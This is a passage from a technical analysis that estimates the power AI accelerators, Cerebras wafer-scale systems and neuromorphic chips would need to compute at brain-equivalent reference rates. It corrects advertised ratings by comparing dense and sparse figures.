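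The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) has the lowest 8-bit efficiency of the current chips. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) gives its speed as 1.2 petaflops and repeats one analyst's unconfirmed figure of 600 watts. Those figures give 2 teraflops per watt, less than the H100 from 2022. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, explain that 500 megabytes of SRAM take up much of the chip and the matrix circuits take up very little. NVIDIA, which licensed the design and hired most of Groq's team, sells the LPU for generating tokens quickly. That job depends mainly on how fast the weights reach the matrix circuits, so peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of the chip's value.

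Meta's MTIA chips are slow but efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists them at up to 2.1 teraflops per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, 50% more than the H100, although even the second version has less than a fifth of the H100's speed. The efficiency figure dates from October 2024 but is still about as good as Rubin's in the same format.

### The 100-megawatt Rubin facility

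A chip's power rating excludes the rest of the data centre, but NVIDIA also rates a complete facility with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a 100-megawatt power supply. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the power for processors, networking and cooling.

NVIDIA gives this facility 160 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, 700 in 8-bit and 1,400 in 4-bit training. The footnotes identify all three as dense ratings. In 16-bit arithmetic, the calculation for the central rate is:

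160×10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 100×10^6 W = 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s per watt

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s per watt = 625 W

The other formats and rates work the same way:

| Format | Teraflops per watt | Low rate (10^14) | Central rate (10^15) | High rate (10^17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 | 62.5 W | 625 W | 62.5 kW |
| 8-bit | 7 | 14.3 W | 143 W | 14.3 kW |
| 4-bit | 14 | 7.1 W | 71 W | 7.1 kW |

NVIDIA also lists a higher figure of 2,000 exaflops for 4-bit inference, which would cut the 71 watts to 50. The footnote labels it sparse. It is only 1.4 times the dense rating, whereas the H100's sparse ratings are exactly double its dense ones, and it relies on hardware that compresses the data as it runs. A brain model may not suit that hardware, so the dense figure is safer to use.

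If eight bits are enough, as Carlsmith guesses, a machine matching the central rate would need about seven times the brain's 20 watts. It would need less power than the brain at the low rate and about 700 times as much at the high rate.

These figures are shares of a machine, and nobody can power only a 14-watt share of a GPU. In 8-bit arithmetic, one Rubin GPU is as fast as 175 brains at the low rate, or 17.5 at the central rate. Running only one brain would still require powering the whole GPU, at up to 2.3 kilowatts, plus the rest of the server. This matters much less at the high rate, because one brain would need nearly six GPUs.

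The ratings also apply only to particular kinds of arithmetic. The 700 exaflops are for 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Reuther and colleagues found that trained models are usually run with 8-bit integers. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a Rubin GPU at 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, one seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point rating. With integers, the central rate would take 10 kilowatts instead of 143 watts.

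Programs that cannot use the matrix circuits at all have a similar problem. The Izhikevich model, for instance, updates each neuron separately and needs about 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU performs 130 teraflops, or 0.052 teraflops per watt of facility power, so the simulation would need about 19 kilowatts even with every circuit busy. The table's figures therefore apply only to a brain-like program that, like today's neural networks, consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications.

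### Shorter numbers or better silicon

Ratings have risen because chips use numbers with fewer bits, have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and are made from better silicon. The first two effects are visible within a single chip, the V100. According to Epoch AI's figures, going from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic about doubles its rating, from 1.6×10^13 to 3.1×10^13 FLOP/s, and using the matrix circuits for 16-bit arithmetic raises it about fourfold more, to 1.2×10^14.

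Comparing chips in the same number format excludes the gain from using shorter numbers. From the H100 to Rubin, rated efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6, depending on Rubin's power setting. Comparing the H100 in 16-bit with Rubin in 4-bit gives a factor of 11 to 14, but that includes a factor of nearly 9 from the change of format.

This division slightly understates the contribution of better chips. On the H100 and B200, each halving of the bits roughly doubles the speed, but on Rubin the step from 16 to 8 bits multiplies it by 4.4. NVIDIA evidently devoted most of its extra circuitry to the short formats. If each halving is counted as only the usual doubling, shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and better chips for the remaining factor of 2.7 to 3.4. Comparing the two chips with 8-bit numbers gives the same 2.7 to 3.4.

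AMD made a similar choice with the MI455X, which is four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, whereas its predecessor was only twice as fast. The MI455X is about 1.7 times as efficient as its predecessor in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.3 times as efficient in 4-bit. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes much of the gain in speed to a newer manufacturing process, which let AMD fit in 72% more transistors, for a total of 320 billion.

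NVIDIA's last two generations of GPUs have brought almost no gain in efficiency at 16-bit precision. The B200 is rated at 2.2 teraflops per watt, the B300 at 1.8 and Rubin at 1.7 to 2.2. The B300 figure assumes the 1,400 watts that NVIDIA allows for each GPU in its GB300 racks.

Published comparisons can make progress look faster by mixing dense and sparse ratings. Philpot says Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell in 4-bit inference, at 50 petaflops against 10, but Rubin's rating is sparse and Blackwell's is dense. With dense ratings for both, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast. It also draws more power, so its speed per watt is 1.8 to 2.3 times that of a 1,200-watt Blackwell GPU. A chart in NVIDIA's datasheet that projects ten times as many tokens per megawatt also compares sparse arithmetic on Rubin with dense arithmetic on the B200.

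### From peak speed to real programs

The main objection to all these figures is that they are calculated peaks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) concludes from Rubin's specifications that NVIDIA estimated the facility's speed rather than measuring it, and expects real workloads to achieve significantly less. The ratings support this conclusion, since each facility's rating is exactly 40,000 times that of one GPU, with nothing subtracted for communication, breakdowns or waiting.

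The 100-megawatt figure is optimistic too. Philpot puts a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at about 190 kilowatts on the lower power setting and 230 on the higher. The facility's 556 racks would draw 106 to 128 megawatts at full power, before cooling. NVIDIA fits them into 100 megawatts by planning for typical instead of maximum power use, with software that shifts unused power between racks. In its tests, previous-generation GPUs running the language model DeepSeek-R1 typically drew 1,000 watts each, although their limit was 1,400. A rack drew 101 kilowatts instead of an expected 136, with no loss of speed.

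Some of the saving also comes from cooling. Rubin racks can use coolant that enters at 45°C, so a site needs its chillers only in the hottest weather. According to NVIDIA, chillers have used as much as 40% of a site's power in the past. Even so, 2,500 watts is only 1.1 to 1.4 times the power of the GPU alone, while Google measured the total energy for serving Gemini at 1.72 times the energy of its accelerators.

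A program that ran all 40,000 GPUs at their rated speed would probably need the full 128 megawatts. On that basis, computing at the central rate would take 800 watts in 16-bit arithmetic, 183 watts in 8-bit and 91 watts in 4-bit. These figures still exclude cooling.

Training comes closest to this, because it multiplies large matrices and reuses each weight many times. How To Scale Your Model gives 80 to 85% of peak for large matrix products on the H100 and B200, which is a reasonable upper limit for Rubin. At 80%, the central rate needs about 1,000, 230 and 115 watts in the three formats. A training run also spends time exchanging results between chips, so its utilisation will be lower. At 40%, the power needed would double.

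Inference can use a far smaller share of the peak, as the Groq 3 LPU shows. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that a rack of 256 LPUs, rated at 315 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, generates 11,000 tokens per second with a model of 31 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, the useful work is:

2 × 31×10^9 × 11,000 = 6.8×10^14 FLOP/s

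That is 0.2% of the rack's rating. At the unconfirmed 600 watts per chip, the LPUs would draw 154 kilowatts, and matching the central rate at this efficiency would take 225 kilowatts. Utilisation would be higher if the rack could serve other users at the same time. The delay probably comes from passing results between chips, because each token must go through every layer of the model before the next can start. Memory is not the bottleneck, since the rack's SRAM could supply all the weights more than a million times a second.

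Memory bandwidth usually limits GPUs. NVIDIA lists 800 petabytes per second for the Rubin facility. Without batching, that allows 8×10^17 FLOP/s with 16-bit weights, or 0.5% of the facility's peak. At full power, the central rate would then take 125 kilowatts instead of 625 watts. Chips limited by memory would draw less than full power, but the reduction would be far smaller than 200-fold.

### Byrnes's 200 kilowatts

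An older estimate shows how much the power required depends on the type of machine. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that existing hardware performed 5 gigaflops (5×10^9 FLOP/s) per watt. At that efficiency, the computation would take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the power of the brain.

Byrnes used the number to argue against double counting. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast when transformative AI would arrive, had multiplied the brain's lifetime computation by about 1,000, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. Byrnes objected that an estimate in FLOP/s already describes a human-made computer, so a further penalty would turn 200 kilowatts into 200 megawatts without justification. The same objection applies to all the power figures here, because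 they describe real chips and already include their inefficiency.

A reader commented that the 200-kilowatt estimate in Byrnes's post was wrong by a factor of 1,000, because a single A100 could perform more than 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 250 watts. Byrnes replied that the figure of 5 gigaflops per watt seemed to have come from a list of supercomputers. He agreed that the GPU was the better comparison and added a note to the post.

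The correction was somewhat too large. The reader put the A100's floating-point speed at about half its integer speed, or more than 5×10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's dense 16-bit figure is 3.1×10^14, so the reader must have been using sparse ratings. With the dense figure, computing at the central rate takes about 800 watts on A100s, and Byrnes's estimate was 250 times too high.

Most of that difference comes from numerical precision rather than the age of the machines. Supercomputer rankings are based on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, and even Rubin is slow at it. Rubin's native 64-bit rating is 33 teraflops, or 13 gigaflops per watt of facility power. That is less than three times the figure Byrnes used, and computing at the central rate would still take 76 kilowatts.

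In a comment under *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the same question, its author estimates that 1,000 GPUs, drawing perhaps a megawatt, could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network if anyone knew how to build one. That is 1 kilowatt per copy, which is close to the A100's figure and about ten times the power of a whole human body. The estimate depends on batching, with all 1,000 copies sharing one set of weights.

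A single brain running alone would have no other copies with which to share each read of the weights. Memory would then limit an H100 to 0.3% of its peak, or 4.8 gigaflops per watt, and computing at the central rate would take 209 kilowatts. Byrnes had guessed in the comments that the supercomputer figure reflected arithmetic on numbers fetched from memory, rather than the matrix operations at which GPUs excel. The 200-kilowatt figure came from the wrong class of machine, but it is about right for a GPU that uses each weight only once per read.

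## Wafer-scale systems from the Cerebras CS-1 to the CS-4

A GPU that reads each weight from memory for a single use leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. Cerebras, an American company founded in 2016, avoids this by keeping the memory beside the cores on a single square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres across. The company's latest system, the CS-4, would need 1.3 to 1.9 kilowatts to match the central rate, based on its dense 16-bit rating. That is about twice what a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs would need, but the comparison favours the wafer if memory is the limit.

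### Making one chip from a whole wafer

Chip factories print the same pattern many times on a round silicon wafer, then cut the wafer into separate chips, called dies. Cerebras leaves 84 dies joined together. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC adds wires across the scribe lines, the blank strips where a saw would normally cut, so cores on neighbouring dies can exchange data. The first version of this joined chip was more than 50 times the size of any other processor on sale, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras's Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning's Speed Barrier*.

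*Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues, 2020) describes the wafer as a mesh of tiles. Each tile contains one core, 48 kilobytes of SRAM and a router linked to the four neighbouring tiles. A core can read its own memory within one clock cycle but can't read any other core's, so cores share data by sending messages, which take about a nanosecond per tile. The compiler fixes the routes in advance. An arriving message can trigger the code that uses it, without an operating system to schedule the work.

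Every wafer has defects, so a chip this large is certain to contain some. Trilogy Systems, founded by the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, failed to build a wafer-scale chip decades earlier, partly because it had no way to handle defects. Cerebras handles them by using very small cores and including spares. The third-generation wafer, the WSE-3, has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are in use, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). For each batch of wafers, Cerebras pays for a custom set of masks that routes the upper layers of wiring around the faulty tiles, and nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine. The small cores probably also explain why the wafer has relatively little arithmetic capacity for its area.

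Gary Lauterbach, then Cerebras's chief technical officer, said that supplying the power was harder than handling the defects. The first wafer ran at about 0.8 volts and needed 20,000 amperes, or 16 kilowatts. If the current entered at the edge, resistance would use up the voltage long before the current reached the middle. Cerebras placed a circuit board over the wafer and delivered the current through a million short copper posts. Silicon, copper and fibreglass expand by different amounts as they warm up, and across a whole wafer the difference could break the connections. The engineers spent a year and a half developing a material to absorb it.

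Cooling also affects how much electricity a site needs. The WSE-3 turns 25 kilowatts into heat, about 54 watts per square centimetre, and water carries the heat away through channels in a copper plate pressed against the silicon. Xie and colleagues report that the water enters at about 21°C, which requires a large chiller plant at the company's Oklahoma site. Rubin racks rarely need chillers. The power figures below are for the computer alone, so they probably leave out more cooling power for a wafer than for a GPU.

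### The CS-1 experiment

The CS-1, released in 2019, was the first commercial wafer-scale system. It had about 380,000 cores and 18 gigabytes of SRAM, and drew 20 kilowatts in total. Rocki and colleagues at Cerebras and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory used it to solve a large set of equations of the kind found in fluid-flow simulations.

They divided a block of space into a grid of 600 by 595 by 1,536 points, where the equation for each point involves the values at that point and its six nearest neighbours. Each core handled one column of 1,536 points. In every iteration, the cores exchanged values with their neighbours, multiplied them by stored coefficients and added the results. They also computed a few totals across the entire wafer. An iteration took 44 operations per point and lasted 28.1 microseconds on average, which gives the speed:

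44 × 600 × 595 × 1,536 operations ÷ 28.1×10^-6 s = 8.6×10^14 FLOP/s

That is 0.86 petaflops, about a third of the machine's peak, so the peak was about 2.6 petaflops. Forty of the 44 operations used 16-bit numbers and the other four used 32-bit numbers. Dividing both speeds by 20 kilowatts gives:

| Basis for the CS-1 | Teraflops per watt | Low rate (10^14) | Central rate (10^15) | High rate (10^17) |
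|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.13 | 0.8 kW | 8 kW | 0.8 MW |
| Achieved by the solver | 0.043 | 2.3 kW | 23 kW | 2.3 MW |

A third of peak is very good for this kind of problem. The solver uses each coefficient in only one multiplication, so on most computers the processor spends its time waiting for memory. On HPCG, a benchmark with similar demands, the top 20 supercomputers reached only 0.5 to 3.1% of their peak. The CS-1 could move three bytes to or from memory for every operation. The solver's messages also suited the mesh, because nearly all of them went to an adjacent tile.

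Rocki and colleagues also solved a comparable problem on Joule, the laboratory's supercomputer. Using 16,384 cores, Joule took about 6 milliseconds per iteration, 214 times as long as the CS-1, on a grid with fewer than half as many points. However, Joule used 64-bit arithmetic. In a separate accuracy test, the mixed 16-bit and 32-bit solver stopped improving at an error of about 1%, while a 32-bit version continued to improve. A brain model might tolerate the lower precision better than an engineering simulation would, if Carlsmith is right that eight bits are enough.

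A more recent paper, *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (Belli and De Sensi, 2026), shows how much of such a lead can disappear when power is counted. In a simulation of heat spreading across a flat grid, the WSE-3 was up to 342 times as fast as an A100. Most of the wafer's results came from a simulator of the chip, which Belli and De Sensi had checked against a real machine. About half of the GPU program's arithmetic was multiplication by zero, but even if an ideal version ran eight times as fast, they estimate that the wafer would still be 40 times faster. However, the wafer's system draws about 100 times as much power as a 250-watt A100 card. Its speed per watt is therefore at best about 3.4 times the A100's, and it is lower than the A100's with the ideal GPU program. A full wafer would do somewhat better, since the largest test used 490,000 of the 900,000 cores.

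The fluid solver's performance on the CS-1 can't be used to predict a neural network's, which could be higher or lower. In a typical neural network layer, every input affects every output, so results have to travel across many tiles instead of just to the next one. The brain's long-distance connections would cause the same problem. On the other hand, neural networks consist mostly of multiply-accumulates, which a core can perform in a single step. In the main part of the fluid solver, each core could only add or only multiply in a given cycle, which wasted at least half of its capacity. The solver's data also fitted on the wafer, taking up 31 of each core's 48 kilobytes, so the result doesn't apply to a network too large for the wafer's 18 gigabytes.

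### Dense ratings from the CS-1 to the CS-4

Cerebras advertises later systems by their sparse ratings: 75 petaflops for the CS-2, 125 for the CS-3 and 750 for the CS-4. NVIDIA's sparse ratings are usually twice its dense ones, but the CS-2's is ten times its dense rating. According to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, the machine skips multiplications by zero. For the largest models, an external memory box stores the weights, removes the zeros and sends only the remaining weights to the wafer. The zeros can be anywhere in the model, whereas a GPU needs them in a fixed pattern.

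The dense rating is the right one to compare with the reference rates, even for a very sparse brain model. Those rates mostly count the operations that follow the arrival of a spike, whereas a sparse rating also counts skipped operations on zeros, which the brain estimate never included. Skipping zeros could still help the machine get closer to its dense rating on a sparse model.

The table gives dense 16-bit figures for each system, with the advertised sparse ratings in brackets. The last column shows the efficiency of whole NVIDIA servers or racks from about the same time.

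| System | Power | Petaflops | Teraflops per watt | Central rate | NVIDIA system, teraflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-1 (2019) | 20 kW | 2.6 | 0.13 | 8 kW | A100, about 0.7 |
| CS-2 (2021) | 23 kW | 7.5 (75) | 0.33 | 3.1 kW | A100, about 0.7 |
| CS-3 (2024) | 23–27 kW | 12.5–15.6 (125) | 0.46–0.68 | 1.5–2.2 kW | B200, 1.26 |
| CS-4 (2026) | 120–140 kW | 75–94 (750) | 0.54–0.78 | 1.3–1.9 kW | Rubin, 1.25 |

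The CS-2's figures come from Gwennap, who says Cerebras withheld its dense speed for years because the design trailed the leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area. For the CS-3, Xie and colleagues use a ratio of eight to one, which gives 15.6 petaflops, while the older ratio of ten to one would give 12.5. The higher figure fits better with Cerebras's claim that the CS-3 doubled its predecessor's performance, since 12.5 petaflops would be an increase of only two thirds. The company also said power use stayed within the same limits, but ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) puts it at about 27 kilowatts, up from 23.

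The CS-4, which Cerebras introduced in August 2026, holds three wafers in one rack. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 dense petaflops per wafer, or 75 for the rack, and cites The Register's estimate that the rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts. The eight-to-one ratio would give 94 petaflops for the rack. ServeTheHome infers about 54 kilowatts per wafer from the company's statement that it doubled the power supply. The rack would then draw 162 kilowatts, which would lower its efficiency to 0.46 to 0.58 teraflops per watt, no better than the CS-3's.

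The CS-4 uses the same silicon as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed. Doubling a chip's clock speed tends to more than double its power, because power normally rises in proportion to clock speed and to the square of voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Cerebras reduced this penalty by moving the last stage of power conversion closer to the wafer, from about 50 millimetres away to half a millimetre. *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (Cerebras, 2026) describes the result as nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage. Operations per watt have therefore hardly changed, and Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect a slight improvement at best. The company's claim of up to ten times the throughput per watt refers to tokens generated, not operations.

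Comparisons between these systems and GPUs should include the power used by the rest of the GPU server. An A100 card is rated at 1.2 teraflops per watt, about ten times the CS-1's efficiency, counting only the card's own power. A server with eight H100s draws 10.4 kilowatts, nearly 1.9 times as much as the GPUs themselves. If the ratio was the same for A100 servers, they delivered about 0.7 teraflops per watt, five times as much as the CS-1 and twice as much as the CS-2. The gap has stayed at roughly a factor of two since then. A Rubin rack delivers 1.25 teraflops per watt if it draws the full 230 kilowatts, which is 1.6 to 2.3 times the CS-4's efficiency.

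The CS-4 uses less power per rack than NVIDIA's Rubin system, but it is also rated for fewer operations per watt. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* puts its power at roughly half the 240 to 250 kilowatts expected of racks with AMD's or NVIDIA's latest GPUs. A Rubin rack, however, is rated at 288 dense petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, three to four times as much as the CS-4.

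Using 8-bit numbers widens the power gap between the CS-4 and a Rubin rack. Xie and colleagues report the same dense speed for the WSE-3 with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. If that is also true of the faster version in the CS-4, matching the central rate with 8-bit numbers would still take at least 1.3 kilowatts. A Rubin rack would need 183 watts with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

The comparison changes for programs that can't use a GPU's matrix circuits, such as the Izhikevich model. Belli and De Sensi give the 32-bit peak of 490,000 WSE-3 cores as 0.858 petaflops, so all 900,000 cores would reach about 1.6 petaflops. Running the model at the central rate would then take 15 to 17 kilowatts on a CS-3, slightly less than the 19 kilowatts calculated for a Rubin facility.

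### Two wafers against 32 H100s

The CS-3 appears far more energy-efficient than NVIDIA's GPUs in *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares three racks of similar size and power, one with two CS-3 systems, one with 32 H100s and one with 24 B200s. It concludes that the CS-3 performs seven times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the H100 and about twice as many as the B200.

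The three speeds have different bases. The 250 petaflops for the two CS-3s is a sparse rating, while the H100s' 32 petaflops is dense. The B200s' 108 petaflops works out to 4.5 per GPU, twice the chip's dense rating, so it must be sparse on NVIDIA's two-to-one basis. Using dense ratings for all three removes the CS-3's lead:

| Rack | 16-bit petaflops as listed | Dense 16-bit petaflops | Power | Dense teraflops per watt | Central rate |
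|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CS-3s | 250 | 31 | 46 kW | 0.68 | 1.5 kW |
| 32 H100s | 32 | 32 | 41.6 kW | 0.77 | 1.3 kW |
| 24 B200s | 108 | 54 | 42.9 kW | 1.26 | 0.8 kW |

The CS-3 is slightly less efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, and about half as efficient as the B200. This comparison already favours Cerebras, because it uses the eight-to-one ratio and the lowest estimate of the CS-3's power. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 is more than twice as efficient as the CS-3 on dense ratings, whereas Kundu and colleagues gave the CS-3 a 3.5-fold advantage per watt.

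A similar problem affects the claim in TechRadar's *The fastest AI chip in the world* that one WSE-3 equals about 62 H100s. This implies 2 petaflops per H100, which is its sparse 16-bit rating. The WSE-3 figure is also sparse, but it assumes eight-to-one sparsity, while the H100 figure assumes two-to-one. By dense ratings, a WSE-3 equals about 16 H100s.

### The case for bandwidth

Cerebras argues in response to such comparisons that peak arithmetic is the wrong measure. In its announcement of the CS-4, Cerebras (2026) calls memory bandwidth the determining factor in both speed and throughput. Gwennap similarly reports that each multiply-accumulate circuit in the CS-2 could use 12 kilobytes of stored data at full speed, compared with 128 bytes on the H100.

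The argument depends on how many operations a program performs for each byte it reads. A WSE-3 can read 21 petabytes per second and perform 15.6 petaflops, so it can run at full speed on a program that performs only 0.74 operations per byte. The newest GPUs need more than 1,000 operations per byte to run at full speed in their fastest number formats. A language model with 16-bit weights that serves one user at a time performs one operation per byte, which is enough to keep the wafer busy but leaves a GPU mostly idle. To run such a model at the central rate, the CS-4 would in theory still need 1.3 to 1.9 kilowatts, compared with 125 kilowatts for a Rubin facility. The same would be true of a brain-sized network running alone.

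There are reasons to discount this advantage. GPUs recover most of their efficiency when they can batch work. The bandwidth of one wafer is also a poor guide to how complete systems perform. Xie, Shan and Chu note that Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but claims to generate text at most 30 times as fast as GPU systems. This may be because a GPU system can split a model over many chips and read all their memories at once. By NVIDIA's figures, 72 Rubin GPUs can together read about 1.4 petabytes per second, one thirtieth of what a CS-4 wafer can.

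Cerebras also compares the bandwidth between cores on one wafer, 53.5 petabytes per second, with the bandwidth between GPUs in a Rubin rack, 260 terabytes per second. This sets traffic inside a chip against traffic between chips, and leaves out the traffic within each GPU.

The more serious limit is that the wafer's bandwidth applies only to data already on it. A CS-4 wafer can exchange 300 gigabytes per second with the outside world, less than a hundredth of a percent of its internal memory bandwidth. More connections would be hard to add because the wires across the scribe lines require all 84 dies to be identical, so every die would need the circuits for outside links, including the many that are nowhere near an edge. When a model is too large for one wafer, Cerebras therefore puts different layers on different wafers and sends only the intermediate results between them. A brain-sized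 network would need more than a thousand wafers just to store its synapses.

Wafers and GPUs therefore complement each other for some work. When a language model reads a prompt, it can use each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits its speed and GPUs do well. When it generates an answer one token at a time, bandwidth matters more. Cerebras plans to pair the CS-4 with AMD's GPU racks and Amazon's Trainium chips for this reason, and Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar arrangement between NVIDIA's GB300 and the CS-3. NVIDIA and Cerebras had not released power figures for that combination when the report appeared.

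### Stacking memory on the wafer

Newer manufacturing processes no longer add much SRAM to a wafer. The amount rose from 18 gigabytes in the CS-1 to 40 in the CS-2, but only to 44 in the CS-3. According to Xie and colleagues, SRAM cells take up as much room in TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process as they did at 5 nanometres. SRAM already fills about half of the wafer, and adding more would leave less room for cores. A CS-4 rack holds 132 gigabytes, compared with 20.7 terabytes of HBM in a Rubin rack (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

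Cerebras plans to build upwards instead. The CS-5, due in 2027, will have a new wafer, and the CS-6 is supposed to have DRAM stacked directly on the processor. DRAM is the denser, slower type of memory from which HBM is made. With more of a model on each wafer, the company expects to run large models on systems a tenth of the current size. Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable and expect problems with heat and mechanical stress. Manufacturers already bond wafers together, but not when an entire wafer has to work as a single chip. If stacking works, a brain-sized network would need fewer wafers, so the whole installation would use less power even if each wafer's operations per watt stayed the same.

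## Measurements on neuromorphic chips and of large brain simulations

Neuromorphic chips, like wafer-scale systems, keep memory beside the cores, but they compute mostly when a spike arrives. At its peak rating, Intel's largest neuromorphic machine could handle 10^14 synaptic events per second on about 700 watts. The low and central reference rates are based on this event rate. Storing the brain's synapses would take about 780 of these machines, with a combined maximum power of 2 megawatts. In actual simulations of cortex, one of the best results so far is 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, or 1.3 megawatts at 10^14 events per second.

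### How a spike travels through a chip

*From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes most digital neuromorphic chips as networks of many small cores, each with its own memory. Because a core's circuits work much faster than a biological neuron, one core can simulate many neurons in turn. Its memory holds the neurons' current states and the weights of their synapses.

When one of these neurons crosses its firing threshold, the core sends out a packet containing the neuron's address. The packet needs an address because the neurons on a chip share wires, whereas a biological spike travels along its own fibre. In a chip such as SpiNNaker, each router looks up the address in a table and forwards the packet, making copies if the neuron has targets in several directions. A receiving core uses the address to find the neuron's synapses in its memory, then adds each synapse's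 weight to the state of the target neuron. If that pushes the target neuron over its threshold, its core sends a new packet.

In event-driven computing, a neuron with 4,000 synapses causes about 4,000 memory lookups and additions when it fires, and very little work while it is silent. These operations also tend to use more energy than delivering the packet that triggers them. On SENECA, a research chip that Yousefzadeh helped to design, the network used little energy compared with the cores because each packet triggers so many operations.

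Silent neurons still take up memory, as do routing tables, which fill about a quarter of the memory on one commercial chip, NeuronFlow. A neuromorphic chip also draws power while idle. *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026) lists Intel's first Loihi chip at 23.6 picojoules per spike (evidently meaning per synaptic event), plus about 1 watt of system overhead. The chip's peak is 37.5 billion events per second, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). At that rate, the overhead adds 27 picojoules to each event, more than doubling its energy. At 1% of the peak, it adds 2.7 nanojoules, over 100 times the event's own energy.

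### Joules per synaptic event

Since most of the work happens at the synapses, researchers compare spiking hardware by the energy it uses per synaptic event. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define this as the energy drawn from the wall socket during a simulation, divided by the number of times a spike reached a synapse. Multiplying by the brain's event rate gives the power needed:

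power (watts) = synaptic events per second × joules per event

At 10^14 events per second, each picojoule per event adds 100 watts, and each nanojoule adds 100 kilowatts. The brain's 20 watts would allow 0.2 picojoules per event. A chip whose synapse model includes ten operations per event could match the central rate at this event rate, but would need 10^15 events per second to match the high rate.

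Energy per event can be converted to teraflops per watt when each event involves a known number of operations and little energy is used for anything else. At one addition per event, 1 picojoule per event equals 1 trillion operations per second per watt. The conversion fails if much of the energy goes to updating neurons. A program with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds updates each neuron 10,000 times per second whether or not any spikes arrive. At 10^14 events per second across 86 billion neurons, each neuron receives about 1,200 events per second. The updates would outnumber the events by more than eight to one, and a simulation of a less active brain would appear less efficient per event.

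Published tables sometimes mix synaptic operations with ordinary operations. Katti and colleagues list IBM's TrueNorth at 400 billion synaptic operations per second per watt and, in the same column, Intel's Loihi 2 at 15 trillion ordinary operations per second per watt. The Loihi 2 figure comes from a very different kind of test, so the two figures don't show that Loihi 2 is nearly 40 times as efficient.

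Intel ran that test on Hala Point, which has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, using an ordinary neural network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each. The engineers had removed 90% of the connections, and only 10% of the neurons were active at a time, so about 1% of the full network's multiplications remained. Intel does not explain how it counted operations, but its rating of 15 trillion per second per watt apparently includes 99 skipped operations for every one performed. Intel also rates Hala Point at 380 trillion synapses per second on a maximum of 2,600 watts, which is about 0.15 trillion per second per watt, a hundredth of the other rating.

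If so, Hala Point would perform about 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt on a network without zeros, one nineteenth of the H100's dense 8-bit rating. On a network as sparse as Intel's, it would achieve 2.7 times the H100's sparse rating. Hala Point also does not need batching, so it suits data that arrives one item at a time, such as video from a camera.

### The chips and their ratings

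The table gives energy per event from peak ratings, except for the upper DarwinWafer figure, which its designers measured.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM TrueNorth (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 0.065 W | 2.5 pJ |
| Intel Loihi 2, one chip (2021) | 1 million | 120 million | 1–2.3 W | about 7 pJ |
| Intel Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | 6.8 pJ |
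| SpiNNaker2, one chip | depends on program | depends on program | 0.39–0.72 W | – |
| DarwinWafer (2025) | 0.15 billion | 6.4 billion | 100 W | 1.6–4.9 pJ |

The capacity figure for Loihi 2 comes from *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026). Published power figures differ. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) uses 1 watt per chip, which gives 1,152 watts for Hala Point. Intel's maximum for the whole machine works out to 2.3 watts per chip, perhaps because it includes more than 2,300 ordinary processor cores that help run the system.

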